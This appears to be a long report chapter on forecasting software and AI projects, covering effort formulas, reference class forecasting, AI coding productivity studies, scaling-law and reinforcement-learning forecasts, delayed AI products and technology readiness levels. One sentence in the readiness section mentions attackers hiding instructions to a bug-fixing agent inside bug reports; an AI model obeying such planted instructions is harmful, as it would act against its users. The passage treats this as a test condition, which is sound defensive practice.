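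Formulas that estimate effort from a project's size need to be calibrated with data from the organisation's own projects. When Chris Kemerer tested several of them on 15 completed business projects in 1987, COCOMO without recalibration was wrong by around 600 per cent on average, and function points by around 100 per cent. Managers also have to know the project's size in advance. The formulas hardly apply to learned behaviour. An agent that turns a bug report into a patch has one input and one output, which count as nine function points whether it fixes 10 or 90 of every 100 bugs.

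Barry Boehm drew the curve that Steve McConnell later popularised as the cone of uncertainty. At the feasibility stage, the true cost may be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, and the range narrows as the project goes on. Managers often assume this means their forecasts will improve by themselves.

In 2006, Todd Little challenged the "cone of uncertainty", the idea that estimates become more accurate as a project proceeds, with data on 106 projects at one software company. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports that these projects took twice as long as first estimated on average, and that the worst overran by close to 700 per cent. Little found that the relative uncertainty about the remaining work stayed nearly the same throughout. A chart of estimated total duration can still show a narrowing cone, because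 the remaining work becomes a smaller share of the total. If the last month of a twelve-month project takes two months, the total changes by only a twelfth, but the forecast for the remaining work was wrong by a factor of two. The data come from only one company, but uncertainty about the remaining work matters to a manager deciding whether to continue.

### Features, faults and releases

A burn-up chart has two lines, one for the features the customer has accepted and one for all the features planned. Suppose the customer has accepted 24 of 40 features in eight weeks, or three a week. At that rate, the remaining 16 would take a little over five weeks. But if the customer also asks for one new feature a week, the gap closes by only two features a week and the team needs eight weeks. An earned value report may not show this growth until someone revises the baseline. A burn-up chart can mislead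 because features differ in size, and a team that does the easy ones first will look faster than it is.

As the software nears completion, managers watch how quickly testers find faults. If they find 40, 20, 10 and 5 in successive weeks, and the halving continues, about 5 remain to be found. Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto gave this idea its standard form in 1979:

Faults found by time *t* = *a* × (1 − e^(−*bt*))

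Here *a* is the total number of faults and *b* is how fast testers find them. A flattening curve can also mean that fewer people are testing, or that they keep running the same tests. Managers can check by having two people test separately. If Ana finds 20 faults and Ben finds 25, and 10 are the same, then Ben has found half of Ana's. If faults are equally easy to find, his 25 are about half of all the faults, so there are about 50 in total. Together they have found 35, so about 15 are still hidden. The estimate is too low if Ana and Ben tend to miss the same faults. The curve also rises again when new code adds faults, as F-35 testers found when updates broke functions that used to work. Retraining an AI model may have the same effect.

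Giving customers working software early tests a project more thoroughly than any of these charts. According to *GAO Agile Assessment Guide* (Leotta, 2024), a presentation on GAO's guidance, American agencies often received working software only years after development began under the traditional "waterfall" approach, in which one phase follows another. Agile teams deliver software in small increments, typically within months. GAO advises agencies to track the number of features delivered, the number of defects and overall customer satisfaction. Its guide also applies earned value to Agile features, so an agency can use both. Because a team can release on time by leaving features out, managers should compare each release with the features planned for it.

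### Reference class forecasting

All these methods look at the project from inside. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who studied errors of judgement, proposed that planners should also look at how similar efforts turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher on large projects, developed their proposal into a procedure:

1. Choose a set of completed projects similar to the new one, before looking at how they did.
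2. For each, divide the actual cost or duration by the estimate made at the same stage, and put the ratios in order.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and find the ratio that would have covered that share of the projects.
4. Multiply the new estimate by that ratio, and adjust further only where there is strong evidence that the project is different.

Suppose ten past projects cost 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 6.0 times their estimates. A sponsor who accepts a one-in-five risk of going over budget should budget 180 for a project estimated at 100, because eight of the ten cost no more than 1.8 times their estimates. The sponsor can also use the list during the project. If spending has passed 150 and the project is unfinished, only the three that cost more than 1.5 times their estimates are still comparable, and the middle one of those cost 2.4 times its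 estimate.

The average of the ten ratios is 1.82 with the one disaster and 1.36 without it, so the average depends heavily on how common disasters are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from companies and half from American government agencies, through freedom of information requests. For the 4,677 projects where the researchers could compare actual with estimated cost, the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8.

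The researchers fitted several kinds of distribution and found that a power law described the upper tail best. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the share that cost more than *x* times the budget is roughly:

(*x* / 2)^(−1.3)

This gives 41 per cent above four times the budget and 12 per cent above ten times. A bell curve that fitted the ordinary projects would make such results practically impossible. Even more projects exceeded ten times their budget than the formula predicts. The exponent also implies that the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects will keep changing sharply as more data comes in.

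About 11 per cent of the projects (495 of 4,677) had cost overruns in the tail. The paper put the figure at 26.5 per cent, but *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explained that this was the share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Delays have a thinner tail than costs. Among the 962 projects with schedule data, the fitted formula implies that about a quarter of those more than 8 per cent late took over twice as long as planned.

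To explain the tail, the researchers simulated projects of 300 components in which an overrun in one component spreads to others that depend on it. The simulated overruns also followed a power law. This is weaker support for the explanation than it looks, because the researchers gave one component 75 dependents and let the initial overrun reach 280 units, the largest ratio in the real data. The simulated tail also began at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice in the real projects.

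### Objections to the data and the class

Only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed to share data, and the sample leaves out terminated projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that both gaps make the results look better than reality, because companies that track their projects carefully probably run them better. That is plausible, but they have no data on the companies that refused. The tail of the overrun distribution had a similar shape for small, medium and large projects, so small projects don't explain it, although the most extreme overrun involved little money. It was a workflow change with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000.

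Overruns differ widely between samples. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27 per cent in 1,471 projects, compared with 80 per cent in the later sample. A heavy tail would make averages unstable in this way, although the mix of projects may differ too. Jørgensen's *How to identify risky IT projects* shows a typical distribution in which 30 per cent of software projects cost at least double their budget, nearly three times the share in Flyvbjerg's data.

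The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. If a project was guessed at 50, approved at 100 and finished at 120, the overrun is 140 per cent against the guess and 20 per cent against the approved figure. Two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, fiercely criticised Flyvbjerg's work on transport, as TransportXtra reported in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. In reply, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) insisted on a consistent baseline and on keeping outliers in the data. They have a good case on outliers, because much of the risk is in the tail. But a consistent baseline helps a manager only if the new estimate comes from the same stage as the baseline.

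The choice of reference class is harder to settle. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that 18 per cent of all projects in its public-sector data went more than 25 per cent over budget, but 41 per cent of data-management projects did. The bug-fixing project involves a lot of data work, so its risk could be put at either figure. A narrow class is more similar to the project but has fewer examples, and anyone who wants a particular answer can look for a class that gives it. Naming the class before seeing its results, and showing the forecast for two or three reasonable classes, makes it harder to choose a class for the answer it gives.

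Managers also tend to think their project is too unusual to compare with any group of past projects. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,300 IT projects and found that perceived uniqueness was not correlated with actual uniqueness but was strongly linked to poor performance. This doesn't show that the belief causes poor performance, since managers may come to see a project as unique after it runs into trouble.

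### When code becomes cheap

Before AI coding tools, a manager could roughly judge progress by how much code a team merged. Code took effort to write, so frequent merges usually meant that work was moving forward. Merged code is now a weaker sign of progress, and two studies from 2026 help show how much weaker.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. In the records of 802 developers, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

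Part of that rise would have happened without the tools. The researchers put the gain at about 1.5 times by comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. The company had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

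The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. This is evidence against the suspicion that engineers simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests. But the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Reverts, in which engineers undo a change, did not become more common, which is some reassurance about quality. None of these figures measures what the added code was worth to customers.

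The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), comes closer to that. It tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

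| Measure | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. A manager who assumed releases would grow as fast as commits would have expected more than twice as many releases as there were. Even the rise in releases may overstate the gain, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the marketplaces they examined but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

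The researchers explain the pattern with bottlenecks: people still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what such a low value does:

Output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

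If code and human work both start at 1 and only the code increases, doubling it raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent. No amount of extra code can raise output by 27 per cent. This is not a limit on what AI can do, because the real process has several stages and later tools may take over some of the human work.

The study leaves out most internal company software and measures quality only indirectly. Developers who adopt a tool may also be about to start a busy period, although matching on the previous 12 weeks reduces that problem. Still, the gap between 17.3 and 1.3 is too large for a manager to ignore. Teams with AI tools need to re-estimate how many pull requests a feature takes, because one that used to take 20 may no longer do so.

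### Work that nobody can list in advance

Earned value suits the parts of the bug-fixing project that the team can list, such as building test environments, but not the search for a training method that raises the agent's score from 40 to 70, because nobody knows how many attempts that will take. Accountants can enter such work as "level of effort", which earns its value as time passes. Its earned value then always equals its planned value, so its schedule index is 1 even if the researchers have learned nothing. GAO advises managers to look closely when more than 15 per cent of a budget is in this category, and research can easily exceed that.

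GAO also describes rolling-wave planning, in which the team plans the next few weeks in detail and leaves later work in broad blocks. This is reasonable for research, but the projected total is only as accurate as the guesses about the later work. Replanning can also lead to what GAO calls a rubber baseline, which keeps shifting to match what the team has spent. Keeping the original plan next to each new version makes these shifts visible.

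Short experiments with a fixed time limit work better for the uncertain part of the project. The team might allow four weeks to find out whether more Java bugs in training raise the agent's score on unseen Java bugs by at least three points. A clear answer either way completes the experiment, and a "no" may save months. But completing many experiments doesn't show that the goal is near, so the team also needs to test a working version regularly on bugs like the customer's.

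Suppose a project's monthly scores are 40, 48, 52 and 54, and its target is 70. If the score keeps rising at its average rate, it will reach the target in three or four months. But the gains have halved each month, and if that continues, the score will never pass 56. Four results are too few to establish a trend, and a new idea could speed up progress, but the results give managers enough reason to ask what that idea is.

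Reference classes remain useful for the project as a whole, even when it has no close precedent. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg recalls telling a Swedish official that he had no data on the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations. The official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges and railways as a floor, assuming nuclear work would be riskier. An AI team could likewise use ordinary IT overruns as a floor, though it would be assuming, without evidence, that its own risk is at least as high.

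Because a few projects overrun so badly, the sponsor of a research project should also set a spending limit at the start, at which someone outside the team reviews whether to continue. A limit of twice the budget would rule out a tenfold overrun, but it would also stop some projects that were about to succeed. Flyvbjerg's data can't show how often that would happen, because it excludes cancelled projects.

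## Can a team schedule a new AI model and check it during training?

The bug-fixing team may decide that no existing model is good enough and train its own. One part of that work keeps to a timetable fairly well, because the length of a large training run is mostly arithmetic. The work before and after the run involves a lot of searching, so each stage needs a product and a condition that closes it. Companies arrange the stages differently and often overlap them, but a plausible plan looks like this:

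| Stage | Deliverable | Evidence that closes the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A frozen, documented training set | Samples pass inspection, and enough text and code remains after filtering |
| Held-out tests | Bugs and texts reserved for testing | A search finds no copies in the training set, and the tests accept good repairs and reject bad ones |
| Small trial runs | A series of small models built by one recipe | Repeat runs end at nearly the same result, and the larger ones stay stable |
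| Prediction | A dated forecast for the large model, with an error range | The same method correctly forecasts the largest trial model from the smaller ones |
| Large run | A base model | The final result falls within the forecast range |
| Post-training | A working agent | The agent reaches its target on held-out bugs like the customer's |
| Release review | A decision with written reasons | Test results for the stated use, a list of known failures, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk |

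The team freezes the data and the tests first because every later measurement depends on them. The test in the prediction row takes little extra compute because the team has already trained the models it needs. If the method can't predict the results of a trial model ten times larger than the others, the team shouldn't use it to guide a run that costs a hundred times more.

Training takes about six calculations per token for each of the network's weights, also called parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 calculations. With 100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. Breakdowns add time, and the trial runs give some idea of how much.

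### Loss as a progress check

The forecast usually comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For each token it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the team averages this over a large sample. A loss of 2.08 is what a model would get if it always gave the right token a probability of one in eight. DeepMind researchers introduced the most widely used formula in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

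L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and *a* set how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how quickly that shrinks as the model grows.
- B and *b* do the same for the limited amount of data.

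A team fits the five constants to the final losses of many separate runs. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) writes out the usual fitting method, which limits how much a few bad runs can affect the fit.

As an illustration, let the trial runs give E = 1.8, A = 480, *a* = 0.35, B = 2,100 and *b* = 0.37. For 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is:

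1.8 + 480 / 3,162 + 2,100 / 27,542 ≈ 1.8 + 0.152 + 0.076 = 2.028

The team checks the run on the fifth day, after 250 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.079, and the team measures 2.100. The measured loss is only 1 per cent higher, but solving the formula for D shows that the model should have reached it after about 166 billion tokens. By this measure the run is a third behind schedule, and the team should look for a fault in the data or the code before it uses the other three-quarters of the budget.

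The formula describes finished runs. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so an unfinished run tends to have a higher loss than the curve predicts. The team can get a fairer figure by copying the model on the fifth day and training the copy briefly with shrinking adjustments. It also needs to know how far off its forecasts usually are. If the forecast for the largest trial model was also off by 0.02, a gap of 0.021 is no reason for alarm.

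Published constants are a poor substitute for the team's own. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points and got a data exponent of 0.366, compared with 0.285 in the original. Ten times as much data removes 57 per cent of the data term with the refitted exponent, but only 48 per cent with the original. A close fit over a narrow range can also mislead. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found that an earlier law from OpenAI disagreed with DeepMind's mostly because OpenAI had left some parameters out of its count and fitted a power law to small models. With parameters counted that way, the relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law among small models, although a power law fits it well over a narrow range.

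### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI used this approach for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a simpler law, L(C) = *a*C^*b* + *c*, where C is training compute and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. It fitted the law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. However, OpenAI published the forecast only after it had succeeded, and a company whose forecast had failed would have had little reason to publish it.

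OpenAI also forecast some of GPT-4's coding results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The company set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate in each group. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works on problems that small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero gives nothing to extrapolate. This is a serious limitation for a team that wants its new model to do something its small models can't do at all.

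### From loss to tasks

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens in a code file are easy. A model can lower its loss by getting better at comments and brackets without repairing one more bug. Even if it does get better at repairs, the test score may not rise in step. Take a repair of 100 tokens that works only if every token is right, and assume that mistakes are independent:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a working repair |
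|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column the ability seems to appear suddenly. Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models scored near chance and large ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a smoother measure, such as the share of correct tokens.

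That reply explains some of the jumps but not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on certain tasks stay near chance until the loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probability the model gives to the listed wrong answers as well as to the right one.

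Both sides of the dispute are useful to a manager. The smoother measure can give an early sign that a model is getting closer to producing working repairs. But the payments company cannot use a repair that is only 98 per cent correct, so the milestone must still use the all-or-nothing score.

Task forecasts often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

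Small choices in an experiment's setup could also change the result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training set looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's.

The 39 per cent figure is not the chance that a company's forecast will come true. Lourie and colleagues used data from two existing projects, and they counted a sudden improvement as irregular even if an S-shaped curve would have fit it. A company can choose to forecast only the tasks that improved predictably in its trial runs. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

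A few months later, a team that included all three of them published one such method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a neural network to forecast scores from the records of many openly available models. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. These small errors are compatible with the hit rate of 39 per cent, because a task with no trend can still be easy to forecast. If every model scores about 25 per cent on a task, for example, it is easy to forecast the next score to within a few points.

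An average error of two points would be good enough for the team's June milestone, since luck alone moves a score of 70 out of 100 by four or five points. But a few errors may be much larger than the average, most likely on tasks where the score jumps suddenly.

*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites 2025 work which found that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their size and design differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. If the team adds a large batch of Java code halfway through the project, loss may no longer predict repairs as it did before, so the team should repeat some of the trial runs.

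### Predicting reinforcement learning

Post-training is harder to forecast, because developers have had no law for reinforcement learning as well established as the one for loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Their models practised on maths problems with checkable answers, and the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the loss formula, their curve is:

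R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H / C)^s)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. M is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with this recipe, H is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 30 per cent, M is 60 per cent, H is 4,000 and *s* is 1, the pass rate reaches 45 per cent at 4,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent at 8,000 and 54 per cent at 16,000. A team aiming for 70 per cent would learn that it can't get there by training longer with this recipe.

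To test the curve, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, ignoring the earliest part, and let the run continue to 100,000. The results stayed close to the extrapolated line. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeat runs suggested that the estimated ceiling was accurate to within about two percentage points.

They also worked in stages that a project could copy. They compared ingredients in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones, and then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours before committing to the largest run. Some recipes that looked better early on had lower ceilings. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, a seemingly minor change, raised the basic recipe's ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

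This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. The GPT-4 forecast extrapolated across a factor of up to 10,000 in compute and used no data from the large run, whereas Khatri and colleagues had to complete a third to a half of a run to predict the rest. A manager could still save half the budget by stopping a run at that point if the forecast is poor.

More worryingly, when the researchers used small batches, meaning few problems per adjustment of the weights, the score on held-out problems kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks stalled. The predicted curve tracks only the held-out score, so anyone watching it alone would have thought the run was on schedule. The study also leaves agents that work over many steps to future research, so it doesn't cover the kind of bug fixing the team has in mind.

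A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), questions the shape of the curve. It argues that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most teams. It also compares the S-shaped curve with a formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly and predicted maths results well up to twice the compute, but their predictions were less reliable for coding and planning.

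The choice between the constant-gain formula and the S-shaped curve can decide whether a project continues. In the example above, the pass rate rose from 45 to 50 per cent when compute doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the constant-gain formula predicts 55 per cent and the S-shaped curve predicts 54, a difference that a team could easily attribute to noise. At 128,000 GPU-hours, the constant-gain formula predicts 70 per cent, which is the target, while the S-shaped curve predicts 59. The constant-gain formula must fail eventually because no pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, but the team can't tell from its own data whether it will fail before the pass rate reaches 70. The safest course is to double the compute one step at a time and compare each result with both forecasts.

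### Announced and actual dates

Companies rarely publish their training curves, so outsiders mostly see only the dates in a schedule. Many of those dates are internal targets that reach the press later.

| Product | First target | Later targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's rebuilt Siri | December 2024, or else spring 2025 (internal) | March 2026 (internal) | Released on 14 September 2026 |
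| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (internal) | June 2025, then "fall or later" | Still unreleased when the press reported the delay in May 2025 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 (public) | None announced | Google dropped it on 30 September 2026 |

Apple's delay has the clearest explanation. In June 2024 the company showed a version of its Siri assistant that could use personal information and act inside apps. Craig Federighi, its software chief, later explained what went wrong in an interview for Ulanoff (2025), *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. He said a first version was working when Apple announced the features, and the company was confident it could finish by December or spring. That version still didn't meet Apple's standard after months of further work, so the company moved to a second design. Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report of an internal meeting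 at which a manager said the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. Apple therefore had a system that worked well enough to demonstrate but was far from ready for daily use.

The second design also missed its target date of March 2026. Shrivastava, in *Apple reportedly pushes back plans to release revamped Siri to iOS 27*, relays a report that shortly before then, testers found it slow and unreliable at interpreting requests. Apple released it in September, 27 months after the announcement (Apple, 2026). Those 27 months reflect a change of plan as well as delay, since Apple had by then used Google's Gemini models to train the new system, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

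Apple's executives have also given different accounts of the rebuilding. Federighi said in 2025 that the second design was not a fresh start, because the first had been about half of it. A year later, his colleague Mike Rockwell said that Apple had torn Siri "to the ground" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). If Rockwell is right, much of what the team had counted as progress in 2024 contributed little to the final product.

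People can disagree about what even a public deadline means. Apple said in March 2025 that the delayed Siri features would arrive "in the coming year" (TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* prints the full statement). Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) points out that the original schedule had also been the "coming year", counted from June 2024. Apple later said that by "the coming year" it meant 2026, and by that reading it delivered on time.

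The evidence on Meta's Behemoth is weaker, because nearly all of it comes from one Wall Street Journal article that relied on unnamed sources and was repeated by other outlets. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* mentions training problems that held back the model's performance. RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model* adds that staff asked whether it was enough of an improvement to justify a release. The reports don't show whether the technical failure or the commercial judgement led to the delay. Meta had already claimed that Behemoth beat rival models on certain tests, and PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns* describes concern that it would fall short of the company's public statements. Fortune (2025) notes that Meta never publicly committed to a date, so it missed only internal targets.

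Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026. The model was delayed, and in July Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, relayed a report that its coding ability was part of the reason. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google then cancelled it while announcing a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, with no date for public release. The delay seems to have begun with the model's quality. The cancellation looks more like a commercial choice, since an older model that trailed its rivals would have been hard to sell beside a newer one, but this is an inference. Google also reorganised its AI laboratory in those months and lost several leaders of the Gemini project, which may have slowed the work.

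None of these reports attributes a delay to safety, unlike the reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. The three cases also can't show how often AI models are late, because they drew attention by being late. A fair estimate would need a list of announced dates compiled before anyone knew which would be met.

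## Can readiness levels show that an AI system is fit for use?

A model can arrive on time and still be unfit for the customer's job. NASA engineers faced a similar problem with new spacecraft parts, and in 1974 one of the agency's researchers, Stan Sadin, drew up a seven-step scale for judging how mature a technology was. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), NASA did not formally define the steps until 1989, and later extended the scale to nine steps. In 1999 GAO recommended the scale for weapons programmes because those that built immature technology into their products were more likely to run late and over budget. The Pentagon endorsed it two years later.

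### The nine levels

Each technology readiness level (TRL) describes the conditions under which somebody has shown the technology working. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) applies the levels to the parts of a system that are essential and also new or risky. It has separate definitions for hardware and software, which in outline are:

| Level | Hardware | Software |
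|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research on basic principles | Research on basic algorithms and mathematics |
| 2 | A proposed use, studied on paper | A proposed use, studied with synthetic data |
| 3 | Laboratory tests of separate parts | Tests of separate components on partly representative data |
| 4 | A rough assembly works in the laboratory | Basic components work together in the laboratory |
| 5 | A more faithful assembly works in a relevant environment | A prototype fits the target system's interfaces and handles realistic problems |
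| 6 | A near-final prototype works in a relevant environment | A partly integrated prototype handles full-scale, realistic problems |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | A well-integrated prototype works in the operational environment |
| 8 | The final system passes its tests | The final system passes its tests, with all serious defects resolved |
| 9 | The final system succeeds in real missions | The final system succeeds in real use, with a team in place to maintain it |

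Under US law, a major weapons programme normally needs official certification that its technology has worked in a "relevant environment" before it can begin full development. The guidebook defines a relevant environment as a test setting that simulates "both the most important and most stressing aspects" of real operation.

For hardware, the stresses are mostly physical. Motion nearly always affects a missile's sensor, so a developer usually has to fly the sensor on an aircraft to reach level 5 and on a prototype or stand-in missile to reach level 6. If motion made no difference, testing the sensor from a tower overlooking a target could be enough for level 5. A few demonstrations in good conditions don't count at either level.

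For software, the environment consists largely of other software, data and people. A team claiming level 5 needs a detailed map of every component that affects the critical one. At level 6 it needs results on problems of realistic size, and at level 7 it must show acceptable performance under heavy load, with real users and with slow or unreliable connections. The Department of Defense also includes cyber attack in the environment. Testing a bug-fixing agent only on honest bug reports would therefore not be enough, because an attacker could hide instructions to the agent in a report.

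A readiness level applies to a technology in a particular use. The guidebook gives the example of a small display that soldiers wear on a helmet. Vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had tried early versions, which was enough for level 6. For level 7, the army would have to test the display with infantry soldiers, who walk long distances in bad weather and come under fire.

### A version for machine learning

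The Pentagon's software table covers learned behaviour only loosely. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) proposed a version for products that learn from data. It has ten levels, starting from 0. Researchers work out an idea at level 0, try it on sample data at level 1 and test it in simulated conditions at level 2. Level 3 is for turning rough research code into a sound prototype. At level 4 the team has to use real data from the intended application, which is often much messier than the research data.

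Level 5 is the handover from researchers to a product team, and projects often stall there because nobody has set aside money and staff for the next steps. Engineers write product-quality code at level 6 and connect it to existing systems at level 7. At level 8 they test the system in its final form, for example in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but nobody acts on its answers. Level 9 is deployment, with continuous checks for changes in the data or in the model's behaviour.

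Every level ends in a review, where a panel either passes the technology or lists the tasks that remain. The panel changes with the work. The head of the research team is the only reviewer at level 0, engineers join at level 3, and the level 8 panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. A team that uses an existing model can enter the scale partway up, but it can't skip a level after that. Lavin and colleagues complain that companies commonly take a pretrained model, adjust it on their own data and deploy it, skipping levels 5 to 7.

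A short document called a TRL card accompanies the technology and records its level, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. The paper's example card is for a tool that helps doctors examine brain tissue. The tool classified five main types of brain cancer with over 97 per cent accuracy, but its card lists it at level 4. The card also records limits that the accuracy figure does not show. A different imaging source would require full retraining, a human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases.

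Technologies can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. This can happen because a team discovers a gap while connecting the parts, because reviewers send a part back, or because the process requires it. Any change to a deployed component sends it back to level 7 or lower, where it has to pass the reviews again. In a NASA project that uses cameras to track meteors, the team was preparing for deployment when it found a promising way to learn from unlabelled images. It sent that feature back to level 7 for the next version, so the rest of the system could go ahead.

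The evidence that the method improves results is weak. The paper describes several projects that used it and asserts that they would have missed problems otherwise, but doesn't compare them with similar projects that didn't use it. The paper also suggests that companies set targets for reaching a level by a certain date. Such targets give reviewers a reason to be lenient, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

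### Testing habits and breadth of use

*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, proposes measuring readiness with a checklist of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure, and monitoring after launch. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals. A team with totals of 6, 6, 5 and 1 therefore scores 1, and can't make up for poor monitoring with excellent data checks.

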